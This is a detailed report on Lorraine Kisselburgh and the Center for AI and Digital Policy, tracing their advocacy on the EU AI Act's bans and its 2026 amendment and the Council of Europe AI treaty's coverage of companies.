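# Lorraine Kisselburgh and the Center for AI and Digital Policy: advocacy on the EU AI Act and international AI agreements

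## Who Kisselburgh and CAIDP are, and what the four agreements do

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Washington. It presses governments to adopt rules for artificial intelligence based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer, founded it in 2020. Lorraine Kisselburgh, a social scientist at Purdue University in Indiana, has been its chair and was a member of its board in July 2026.

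Much of CAIDP's work concerns four international texts: the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The AI Act is a law, and the convention is a treaty. The OECD and UNESCO texts are recommendations that governments have endorsed but are not legally required to follow.

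### Kisselburgh's career

Kisselburgh worked in computing before she studied its social effects. According to *Lorraine Kisselburgh*, a short biography from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group in Washington, she spent over twenty years as chief information officer of a large college. *Lorraine Kisselburgh*, a profile from CERIAS, the Purdue computer security centre where she is a fellow, gives a more modest account, in which the twenty years also include programming, analysis and systems administration. She took her doctorate at Purdue in 2008 with a dissertation on the social structure of privacy, and joined the university's communication department as an assistant professor.

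Her related research covers data mining, location privacy, and how attitudes to privacy differ by age, gender and culture. With funding from the US National Science Foundation, she also developed a framework for strengthening ethical reasoning among science and engineering researchers. By 2022, she was a former professor who still lectured at Purdue, according to USENIX's *Lorraine Kisselburgh*.

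She did her policy work largely through the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society with about 100,000 members. In 2018 she served on the task force for its code of ethics. She also sat on the executive committee of its US policy committee and led a working group on Facebook and data privacy. ACM lists her as chair of its Technology Policy Council from 2019 to 2021, and she was the first to hold the post. The council sets the agenda for ACM's policy work worldwide and coordinates its regional groups, according to *Lorraine Kisselburgh Named as Chair of New ACM Technology Policy Council* (2020), from Purdue's CERIAS. ACM offers governments nonpartisan technical advice, while CAIDP, which she has also chaired, campaigns for particular rules.

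### The Universal Guidelines for AI

Kisselburgh spent part of 2018 as Scholar in Residence at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Rotenberg then led. There she helped develop the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil society statement of twelve principles published that October. CAIDP, which was founded later, lists promoting the guidelines among its goals.

Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021) explain in *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* that the guidelines give rights to people subject to automated decisions and impose duties on the institutions that build or use the systems. The right to transparency, for instance, entitles a person to know the factors, logic and techniques behind a decision about them. The right to human determination allows a person to insist that a human make the decision. Institutions must ensure accuracy, security and public safety, and must avoid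 unfair bias.

The guidelines also prohibit secret profiling and social scoring. In social scoring, an authority combines data about someone's conduct into a general score that can affect their access to work, housing or travel. The guidelines also require an institution to shut down a system it can no longer control, a duty that Kisselburgh and Rotenberg would apply to both power grid controllers and semi-autonomous weapons. More than 300 experts and 60 organisations endorsed the guidelines.

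The amendments CAIDP sought to the EU AI Act repeat the shutdown duty almost unchanged. This is the clearest documented link between Kisselburgh's own work and CAIDP's positions, but she and Rotenberg wrote the guidelines with computer scientists and legal experts, and nothing shows which clauses were hers.

### Her role at CAIDP

CAIDP's *Team* page has the heading "CAIDP Chair" above Kisselburgh's name. The entry is undated, but it describes her ACM chairmanship in the present tense, which suggests that the biography dates from 2020 or 2021. CAIDP has since revised other entries on the page, so the heading could be newer than the biography. In July 2026, the board list in CAIDP's *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy* had fourteen names, including Merve Hickok as president, Ursula Pachl as secretary and Pablo Molina as treasurer. It listed Kisselburgh without an office and gave nobody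 the title of chair. The dates when she became chair and left the post are undocumented.

In an American non-profit, the chair normally presides over the board, which approves the budget and supervises the executive director. A chair may also shape policy or speak in public, but the title alone doesn't show that they do either. Rotenberg, the executive director, and Hickok, the president and policy director, speak publicly for CAIDP most often. Hickok teaches data ethics at the University of Michigan and testified on AI policy before a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2023. She also commented for CAIDP when the AI convention opened for signature, in its *Council of Europe Unveils First Global AI Treaty, Garnering Initial Signatories*.

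Kisselburgh has signed at least two pieces that CAIDP lists among its publications. One is a July 2023 *New York Times* letter, signed with Hickok and Rotenberg, on the perils of AI and limits on its development. The other is the 2021 article with Rotenberg, which is about American policy but briefly mentions three of the four agreements. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg wrote that they were "especially pleased" to see proposals against social scoring in the draft EU AI Act and the draft UNESCO Recommendation. They also described the OECD AI Principles as the first global framework for government policy on AI. Rotenberg signed the article as CAIDP's founder, while Kisselburgh signed as a Purdue fellow and former ACM chair, without mentioning CAIDP.

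Kisselburgh is on record welcoming two drafts and commenting on a third text. She has no documented statement on the AI convention, and no documented list of demands on the other three agreements. CAIDP's positions in those negotiations therefore have to be credited to the organisation rather than to her.

### How CAIDP works and who pays for it

CAIDP began in July 2020 as a project of a think tank, the Michael Dukakis Institute, according to InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's directory of advocacy groups. Rotenberg had just left the Electronic Privacy Information Center after leading it for 26 years. CAIDP later incorporated in Washington as an independent body and obtained charitable status under US tax law on 20 December 2021. A Brussels organisation, CAIDP Europe, followed in May 2024. In *Strategic Priority 1*, it promised to argue for a "rights-based approach"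 as the EU AI Act is enforced.

CAIDP's main work is sending written statements to governments and international bodies, sometimes in answer to a public call for comments and sometimes unasked. Its own list of these statements starts in early 2021, and the recipients include the European Parliament, the OECD, the G20, Colombia and Lesotho. In March 2025 it sent seven, on subjects as different as the electricity use of data centres and military AI. At that rate it is spreading itself thinly, since its staff list has fourteen people, five of them teaching fellows.

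CAIDP also meets legislators. Its *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* page lists meetings in Washington with visiting members of the European Parliament in November 2021, May 2022 and November 2023. The first group included Dragoș Tudorache, who became one of the two members steering the Act through Parliament. CAIDP gives names and dates but doesn't say what anyone agreed to, so the meetings show only that it had access to these legislators.

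CAIDP sometimes takes part in drafting. When the EU drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can serve many tasks), CAIDP joined the plenary and three working groups. It then objected that the third draft had moved away from the spirit of the AI Act.

Much of CAIDP's other work is training. In its AI Policy Clinic, participants research and write about AI policy in teams under team leaders and teaching fellows, according to CAIDP's *Fall 2025 Research Group*. CAIDP also awards a certificate in AI policy, and some recipients stay on. Christabel Randolph, now associate director, holds one, according to CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group*. CAIDP also publishes an annual index that grades countries on their AI policies.

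Some of CAIDP's people have worked for or advised international bodies. Rotenberg served on the OECD's expert group on AI, and Wonki Min, a CAIDP board member from 2021 to 2023, chaired it. Anne Carblanc, a senior adviser, used to head the OECD division for digital economy policy. Doaa Abu-Elyounes, who is on the board, has worked at UNESCO on the ethics of AI. These ties help explain how a small organisation gets heard, but they also make its influence harder to measure, because someone who advised the OECD as an expert was not necessarily acting for CAIDP.

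Foundations and individuals fund CAIDP. Its donor list includes Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Minderoo Foundation, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, the privacy campaigner Alastair Mactaggart, and two CAIDP board members, Ivan Fong and Len Kennedy. No AI company is on the list, although internet fortunes fund some of the foundations. CAIDP gives no amounts, leaves two donors anonymous and does not say the list is complete, so the list does not show how much CAIDP depends on any one donor.

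### The four agreements compared

| Agreement | Body behind it | Date | Does it bind? | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024 | Yes, as law in every EU member state | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, including suppliers based elsewhere |
| AI convention | Council of Europe | Adopted May 2024, open for signature since September 2024 | Yes, but only for parties that ratify it, once it is in force | States in Europe and beyond, and the EU; its duties reach public authorities more firmly than companies |
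| OECD AI Principles | OECD | 2019, revised 2024 | No | Governments that endorse them |
| UNESCO Recommendation | UNESCO | November 2021 | No | UNESCO's member states, 193 at adoption |

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four agreements that puts duties directly on companies. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) calls it the world's first omnibus AI regulation and traces its design to European product safety law. The Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers, sets stricter rules for the higher tiers, and bans a few practices.

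The EU made the Act through its ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a text on 21 April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, then each worked out their own version. In Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees did most of the work, and Parliament settled its position in June 2023. Negotiators from the three institutions then met behind closed doors in what Brussels calls a trilogue. The decisive session lasted about 36 hours and ended on 8 December 2023. Parliament and the Council still had to approve the result by formal vote.

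An outside group can try to influence a law at each of these stages. CAIDP wrote to Parliament before the Commission had published its proposal, commented on the proposal in July 2021, and later urged the Swedish government, which chaired the Council in early 2023, to finish the trilogue within six months. Outside groups have less room to influence the text as the process goes on, because most amendments have been proposed by the time the trilogue starts. A law can also be changed after it is in force. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to amend the Act. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, criticized the deal in *AI Omnibus deal* for delaying key protections. The amendment took effect that July, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

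The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, with 46 member states including Turkey and the United Kingdom. Its member governments negotiated the AI convention, a treaty, with the EU and several countries from outside Europe. They adopted it on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Ten parties signed it on the first day, 5 September 2024, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and the EU.

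A state must ratify a treaty, not just sign it, before it is bound to carry it out, and in many states ratification requires a vote in parliament. The AI convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that have ratified. States that did not take part in the negotiations can be invited to join later if every existing party agrees, according to a commentary in a University of North Carolina law journal, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). A state that ratifies must bring its own laws and practice into line with the treaty, so the treaty affects companies only through what their governments do.

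CAIDP has overstated its part in this treaty. In spring 2024, it wrote in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* that it had worked closely with the Council of Europe since work on the text began "almost five years ago". That would be 2019, a year before CAIDP was founded. CAIDP cannot have been involved that early, though Rotenberg or some of its partners may well have been.

OECD governments adopted the OECD AI Principles fourteen months before CAIDP began, so CAIDP had no part in writing them. It could only urge more governments to endorse the principles, argue over the 2024 revision, and press countries to keep the commitments they had already made. The UNESCO Recommendation came in November 2021, after CAIDP had started work. Neither text needs ratification, and no court can enforce either one against a government.

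## The EU AI Act: what CAIDP wanted banned and what the law bans

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned four practices: AI that manipulates people without their awareness, AI that exploits the vulnerability of children or disabled people, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases. CAIDP supported the proposal but wanted a longer list and fewer exceptions. Seven weeks before the proposal came out, CAIDP had told Parliament that the matter was urgent because legislation is slow and mass surveillance could take hold before anyone had debated it.

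### What CAIDP asked for

In its 28 July 2021 statement on the proposal, CAIDP argued above all that every ban should apply equally to public bodies and private companies. If a system threatens people's fundamental rights and harms society, CAIDP wrote, "it does not matter which entity uses it". The proposed ban on social scoring did not meet this standard because it applied to public bodies but not to private companies.

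The statement also called for new bans on biometric recognition for mass surveillance, whether by face, gait or voice, and on any sorting or scoring of people by their biometric features. It sought to ban predictive policing, in which software forecasts crimes or offenders, and emotion recognition, in which software infers feelings from signs such as facial expressions. CAIDP called emotion recognition pseudoscientific. This objection is weaker than the one based on rights, because it would no longer apply if the technology came to work.

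The Act permits "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or border control, if they meet certain conditions. CAIDP wanted certified outside assessors with no conflict of interest to check these systems. It also wanted asylum seekers to have the same protection as everyone else, and objected to testing border technology such as fingerprint and face scanning on them.

In another statement, CAIDP made a dozen recommendations on a "Report" without giving its title or date. This was probably a draft from Parliament, either the lead committees' report of April 2022 or an earlier one by a special committee on AI. CAIDP thought the report would make the proposal's problems worse, and it rejected the idea that regulation and innovation conflict. In March 2022, CAIDP (2022) also asked the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy regulators, to look closely at parts of the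 draft Act that might weaken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

In its list of changes for the trilogue, written shortly before or during Sweden's presidency of the Council, CAIDP repeated most of its earlier demands. It also called for impact assessments before use, rules for general-purpose AI, a duty to shut down systems that humans no longer control, and an end to the exclusion for national security. CAIDP wanted the talks finished by the end of June 2023, which proved unrealistic because Parliament didn't adopt its position until 14 June.

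### What the law bans

Parliament's position included much of what CAIDP wanted banned. It would have prohibited predictive policing, biometric categorisation, and emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. Governments weakened some of these bans in the trilogue. The table compares CAIDP's demands with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| CAIDP's demand | Article | What the Act does | Result |
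|---|---|---|---|
| Bans that bind companies as well as authorities | 5(1) | Seven of the eight bans cover both; the ban on live biometric identification covers only law enforcement | Partly met |
| Ban on social scoring, whoever does it | 5(1)(c) | Bans scores that lead to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | Met |
| Ban on biometric mass surveillance | 5(1)(e), 5(1)(h) | Bans untargeted scraping of face images, and live identification by police with three exceptions | Partly met |
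| Ban on emotion recognition | 5(1)(f) | Bans it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
| Ban on predictive policing | 5(1)(d) | Bans predictions about a person that rest solely on profiling or personality traits | Partly met |
| Ban on biometric categorisation | 5(1)(g) | Bans inferring race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits | Partly met |
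| No broad exclusions for law enforcement | 5(1)(d), (g), (h) | Keeps exceptions for police, some of them with safeguards | Refused |
| No national security exclusion | 2(3) | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Refused |
| Independent conformity assessment | 43 | Lets most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves; requires an outside body in some other cases | Partly met |
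| Impact assessment before use | 27 | Requires one from public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Partly met |
| Equal protection for asylum seekers | 14(5), 49(4), Annex III | Treats many migration systems as high-risk, but allows weaker human checks and keeps their registration out of public view | Refused |
| Shutdown of systems no longer under human control | 14(4)(e) | Requires a way to stop a high-risk system, without a general duty to shut it down | Partly met |
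| Rules for general-purpose AI | 51–56 | Puts duties on the developers of these models | Met |

CAIDP gained nothing on some of the demands marked "partly met", because the 2021 proposal already required outside assessment for some systems and a way to stop high-risk ones. But the final law added the impact assessment and the limits on emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric categorisation, and it extended the social scoring ban to companies.

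The most detailed exceptions concern live facial recognition and similar techniques. Under Article 5, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, police may use them only where national law allows it. They may search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if the request is refused.

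This ban does not cover a shop that scans its customers' faces for its own purposes, although the GDPR still applies. CAIDP had complained about a ban that applied to authorities but not companies, and the final Act keeps that limit.

### A private company that scores people

Suppose a company scores prospective tenants using two years of their social media posts, purchases and friendships. It sells the scores to landlords, who reject applicants with low ones.

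The draft ban that Kisselburgh and Rotenberg welcomed in 2021 covered scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, so this company could have sold its scores to private landlords but not to a city housing office. The GDPR would have applied either way.

CAIDP's principle would have closed that gap by extending the ban to private companies. CAIDP also wanted to ban companies from any score-based profiling unless they had first met all their legal obligations and carried out an impact assessment. Even a modest score based on unpaid rent would have been illegal without that assessment.

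Article 5(1)(c) as adopted applies no matter who produces the score. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Refusing someone a flat because of their friendships and old posts very probably counts as bad treatment in an unrelated setting. A company that broke this rule would risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

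If the company used only records of past rent payments, and landlords asked applicants with poor records for a somewhat larger deposit, the score would probably be lawful. A recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* protects lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose. If the result amounted to a credit score, the system would instead be high-risk, and Article 27 would require its users to carry out an impact assessment. Many real cases will fall between these two, and *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, calls for a case-by-case assessment.

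### The case for exceptions

Police may use live identification for three purposes. Governments wanted exceptions because, in each case, a delay in finding someone could lead to a death or let a dangerous suspect escape. According to Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, governments in the Council generally argued that the Act should treat predictive policing as high-risk instead of banning it. Police could then use the software if they documented it and kept a human in charge.

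Governments had a legal argument for exempting national security, because the EU's founding treaty leaves it to the member states. The Council added the exemption to its version of the Act, and campaigners quoted in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* opposed it as a blanket exemption. The adopted wording is somewhat narrower than that, because a company that sells the same face recognition system to an intelligence service and to the police must still comply with the Act.

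Much of what the public knows about the governments' demands in the closed talks comes from the governments' opponents. EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), dated the day the talks ended, accused governments of trying to keep AI "lie detectors" for policing and migration control. The final text supports this accusation, because its ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover policing or migration control.

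Industry was more concerned with the cost and breadth of the rules. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, answered the Commission's consultation one day after CAIDP's statement. CIPL (2021) raised concerns about the breadth of the definitions in Article 5, which covers prohibited practices. It also favoured letting companies assess their own products (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *CIPL Responds to the EU Commission's Consultation on the Draft AI Act*). Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper, and developers know their systems better than an inspector does, but it leaves them to judge their own work. The Act is much closer to CIPL's position on self-assessment than to CAIDP's.

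### Did Parliament take up CAIDP's ideas?

CAIDP congratulated Parliament's two lead committees on adopting three of its five recommendations on risks to society: explicit protection of children's rights, complaints and remedies for groups, and more protection against misinformation. The other two concerned the environment and disability rights.

All three are partly reflected in the final Act. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to consider the effects on people under 18, but the Commission's proposal already contained a similar duty. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the authority that supervises the market, and Article 110 allows collective lawsuits under an existing EU directive. On misinformation, Article 50 requires labels on deepfakes, and Annex III classes AI meant to sway voters as high-risk. Parliament also wanted to class the recommender systems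 of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the negotiators dropped that.

CAIDP's count may well be right, but it doesn't show who persuaded the committees, because others had asked for much the same, some of them earlier. In June 2021, over a month before CAIDP's statement, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposal. They called for a ban on automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including by gait and voice. They also wanted to ban social scoring of any kind, biometric categorisation by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, and most emotion recognition. So four of CAIDP's main demands were already before Parliament, made by regulators whose advice the Commission had formally requested.

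Campaigners had started even earlier. EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* describes more than a year of advocacy for such limits, and CAIDP had backed a European citizens' initiative against biometric mass surveillance in March 2021. In November 2021, a coalition published nine recommendations for the Act. By spring 2022, the coalition had 123 signatories, according to Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022), and was comparing the committees' draft with those recommendations.

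Other groups made claims like CAIDP's. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022) announced that the committees had embraced many of its key amendments. Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote that the Commission's original proposal incorporated several of CIPL's recommendations. So many organisations made overlapping requests that nearly all of them could find at least one of their own in the result.

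### The guidelines and the code of practice

When the Council approved the Act in May 2024, Karine Caunes, the director of CAIDP Europe, called it "a historic achievement" in CAIDP's *Council of the European Union Approves EU AI Act*. Her organisation then co-signed a letter, led by the European consumer organisation BEUC, asking for independent supervisory authorities in each country to enforce the Act, according to CAIDP's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*.

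The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. In the consultation beforehand, CAIDP Europe had asked for the bans to cover private companies explicitly, which the wording of most of them already did. It also wanted the Commission to treat dark patterns (designs that trick users into choices) as manipulation, and to separate the duties of those who sell a system from the duties of those who use it.

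The guidelines distinguish between sellers and users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. They also apply the bans to general-purpose systems, so a company can't escape a ban by arguing that its product has many other uses. But the guidelines are not binding, and by early 2026 no authority had announced enforcement of the bans.

CAIDP Europe also advised the Dutch data protection authority on social scoring. It asked for concrete criteria, independent review and clear rules on reusing data collected for another purpose. Its examples included the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, welfare algorithms in Rotterdam and France, and an Austrian system for classifying job seekers. Only one of its seven examples, a Meta advertising tool, came from a private company, although CAIDP had fought hardest for a ban that covered companies. Two others came from Serbia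 and the United Kingdom, whose authorities the Act does not cover.

CAIDP had less success with the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the Act. In its comments on the first draft, CAIDP asked for risk assessments of all such models before release, accredited outside evaluators, and recognition of large-scale violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk. The third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional, which CAIDP called "unacceptable". CAIDP also complained that the draft required developers to publish little more than their contact details and weakened protection for copyright holders.

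The final code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. It names four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When developers look for further risks, they must consider a broader list that includes fundamental rights. That improves on the third draft but falls short of what CAIDP wanted. Developers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, but the code only encourages them to make the documents public. It requires outside evaluation of the most advanced models, with exceptions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter of November 2026 in which several groups objected that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations.

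### The 2026 amendment

Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* describes the Act's implementation as "visibly off track" when the Commission proposed to amend it on 19 November 2025. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers the general duty in Article 27 to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Police must already complete such an assessment before using live facial recognition, because Article 5 has required one since February 2025.

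The amendment also extended Article 5 to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent (often called "nudification" apps) and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Several political groups in Parliament and several governments had pushed for these bans, which were not in the Commission's proposal.

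Industry wanted the delay. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argued for more time and for abolishing the duty to register high-risk systems. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) replied that industry itself was mainly responsible for holding them up.

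A developer may exempt its system from most of the rules if it decides that the system, though on the high-risk list, poses no significant risk. Article 49(2) requires the developer to record that decision in a public database. The Commission proposed deleting this duty, for an estimated saving of €100 per company. The European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators* cited that figure to argue that the change wasn't worth the loss of oversight. Parliament and the Council restored the duty in their negotiating positions, but required less information in the database. In its advice to the Dutch authority, CAIDP Europe had described the same self-exemption as a loophole.

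CAIDP has no documented position on the amendment. Neither CAIDP nor CAIDP Europe signed EDRi's 2025 letter or its two later ones, *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), which had 133 signatories, and *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026). As of July 2026, CAIDP's list of public statements had no entry on the subject. But the latest entry dates from October 2025, a month before the Commission proposed the amendment, so CAIDP may have stopped updating the list. Its earlier arguments count against delay. In its appeal to the Swedish presidency, it warned that without a law in force, companies and governments would deploy AI without the necessary safeguards.

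## The Council of Europe convention: whether companies and national security are covered

CAIDP was closer to the drafting of this treaty than to the drafting of the AI Act, at least at first. In 2019 the Council of Europe set up an expert committee, CAHAI, to study whether an AI treaty was feasible and what it should contain. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, says he was a member of both CAHAI and the committee that later negotiated the text. He credits his colleagues Hickok, Christabel Randolph and Afi Blackshear with contributing to CAIDP's work on the treaty, but does not mention Kisselburgh.

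### How the talks closed to outsiders

CAHAI unanimously recommended a binding treaty in December 2021. CAIDP had supported the idea but was not the first to raise it. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had called for a binding instrument in October 2020, three months after CAIDP began work.

The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, then told a new committee to draft a treaty "of a transversal character", meaning one that cuts across sectors. Critics of a narrower treaty later cited this phrase as evidence that the ministers wanted the treaty to cover companies. The new committee first met in Rome in April 2022. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe joined the talks, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as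 observers.

The EU caused the first delay because it wanted to settle its own AI Act before committing to a treaty. In a letter on CAIDP's website, civil society groups said they were "surprised and disappointed" by an EU statement that effectively suspended its member states' participation.

The United States then asked for the drafting to be done in closed meetings so that countries' positions would not become public. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the committee never formally agreed to this and that the secretariat recorded the American proposal in the minutes as if it had been decided. On 17 January 2023, CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials protested against their exclusion from the drafting group, according to CAIDP. Civil society groups also asked to observe the drafting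 group's sessions.

The protest failed. Observers could still speak and propose wording at the full committee's plenary meetings, but the governments did the drafting beforehand. The closed sessions also shut out industry and the Parliamentary Assembly. Campaigners were not the only ones to complain. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of parliament who followed the talks for the Assembly, complained in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the drafting group settled the treaty's scope so late that the plenary had "no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

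### The dispute over companies

The United States wanted the treaty to apply only to public bodies. In mid-2023 it proposed that each state could choose to extend the treaty to companies by making a declaration. *From EU's AI ambitions at risk*, a repost of a June 2023 Euractiv article, explains that states normally accept a whole treaty and then declare which parts they will not apply, which can be embarrassing. Under the American proposal, a state could instead exclude companies by doing nothing. The United Kingdom, Canada and Israel supported limiting the treaty to public bodies, while the EU opposed it.

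Some American legislators disagreed with their government. On 23 October 2023, seven members of Congress wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, asking him to let civil society take part fully and to support a treaty that covered both public and private AI systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2023). They pointed out that the Biden administration itself had called companies' voluntary commitments "only a first step". Their requests match CAIDP's, but the letter does not mention CAIDP.

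A draft published in December 2023 contained three options for covering companies. Option A covered them on the same terms as public bodies, while options B and C set weaker duties. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reports that hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter sponsored by CAIDP in January 2024 that opposed an exemption for companies.

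On 24 January, during the committee's plenary session, the software trade association SIIA, the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance wrote to Blinken, urging him to reject binding standards for private industry. A notice on SIIA's website, *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* (2024), describes the letter as a response to a "competing letter" from CAIDP. The notice's title misstates the groups' position, since they wanted the carve-out.

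That session ended in stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that bound companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The EU proposed a text without an automatic exemption, but its members were divided. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* lists Germany, France, Spain and four other EU countries as willing to accept a narrower treaty if more states would join it.

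On 5 March, AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) called on the negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. About ninety organisations signed it, including CAIDP. Rotenberg and Hickok also signed as individuals, but Kisselburgh is not among the signatories. AlgorithmWatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law collected the signatures, so CAIDP did not lead the campaign.

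The committee finished its work that month with a compromise that lets each state choose how to deal with companies. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

### Who had the better arguments?

Hickok and John Shattuck, who teaches diplomacy at Tufts University, made the case for covering companies while the last session was under way. In *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argued that the problems with AI were clearest in the private sector, where biased systems affect hiring, credit and insurance. After the talks, CAIDP went further and said that private-sector systems have the greatest impact. That claim is harder to defend, because a government can use AI to detain people or stop their benefits, and most of CAIDP Europe's own examples of harmful social scoring came from public authorities. But to argue for covering companies,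 CAIDP only needed to show that they do enough harm to justify regulation.

Ævarsdóttir made a stronger argument that European human rights law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors, so a treaty that ignored companies would fall short of Council of Europe members' existing duties. This argument has less force against the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

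Hickok and Shattuck also pointed out that the OECD AI Principles, which the United States had helped to lead, do not distinguish between public and private systems, so the United States had already accepted the same standards for both sectors. It was not necessarily inconsistent, however, because the principles are not binding and a government can reasonably endorse a standard that it would not accept as a legal duty.

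They proposed that a reluctant state join the full treaty and take a "derogation", which lawyers would usually call a reservation, when it ratified. The United States could then have kept its companies out without lowering the standard for everyone else, but with the disadvantage of having to exempt them openly. The idea was practical, and a late draft included a similar opt-out. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions. The final treaty does not allow this, since the only reservation it permits concerns the division of powers in federal states.

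The trade groups were largely wrong to say that binding duties would hand authority over American companies to "an unelected European body". Even if the United States ratified the treaty, it would apply to American companies only through American law, and the Council of Europe could not fine them. A conference of the participating governments can make non-binding recommendations, and states must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The groups' main evidence of European hostility was the Digital Markets Act, under which five of the first six companies singled out for regulation were American, but that is an EU law, not a Council of Europe one.

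Their objection about domestic rule-making was better. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of AI bills, and state legislatures were considering more than 170. If the United States had ratified a treaty covering companies, it would have accepted international duties before Congress had decided what it wanted. But the conflict would probably have been small, because the treaty's duties are very general and a country can often meet them with its existing laws. This also weakens CAIDP's case, since covering companies fully would have changed less than either side suggested.

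### What Article 3 requires

Article 3 of the treaty deals separately with AI used for the state and AI that companies use on their own account.

Each party must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The treaty's explanatory report, reprinted with Rotenberg's article, defines public authorities to include bodies at every level, from a town council to a supranational organisation, and private persons who exercise official powers. The treaty also covers a company's work running a public service under contract.

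For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It has two options:

- It can apply the treaty's principles and duties, in Chapters II to VI, to companies.
- It can take "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or voluntary and need not include a new law.

The state must declare which option it has chosen when it signs or ratifies, and it can change its declaration at any time. Under either option, it must respect its existing human rights obligations. It must also report on what it has done within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

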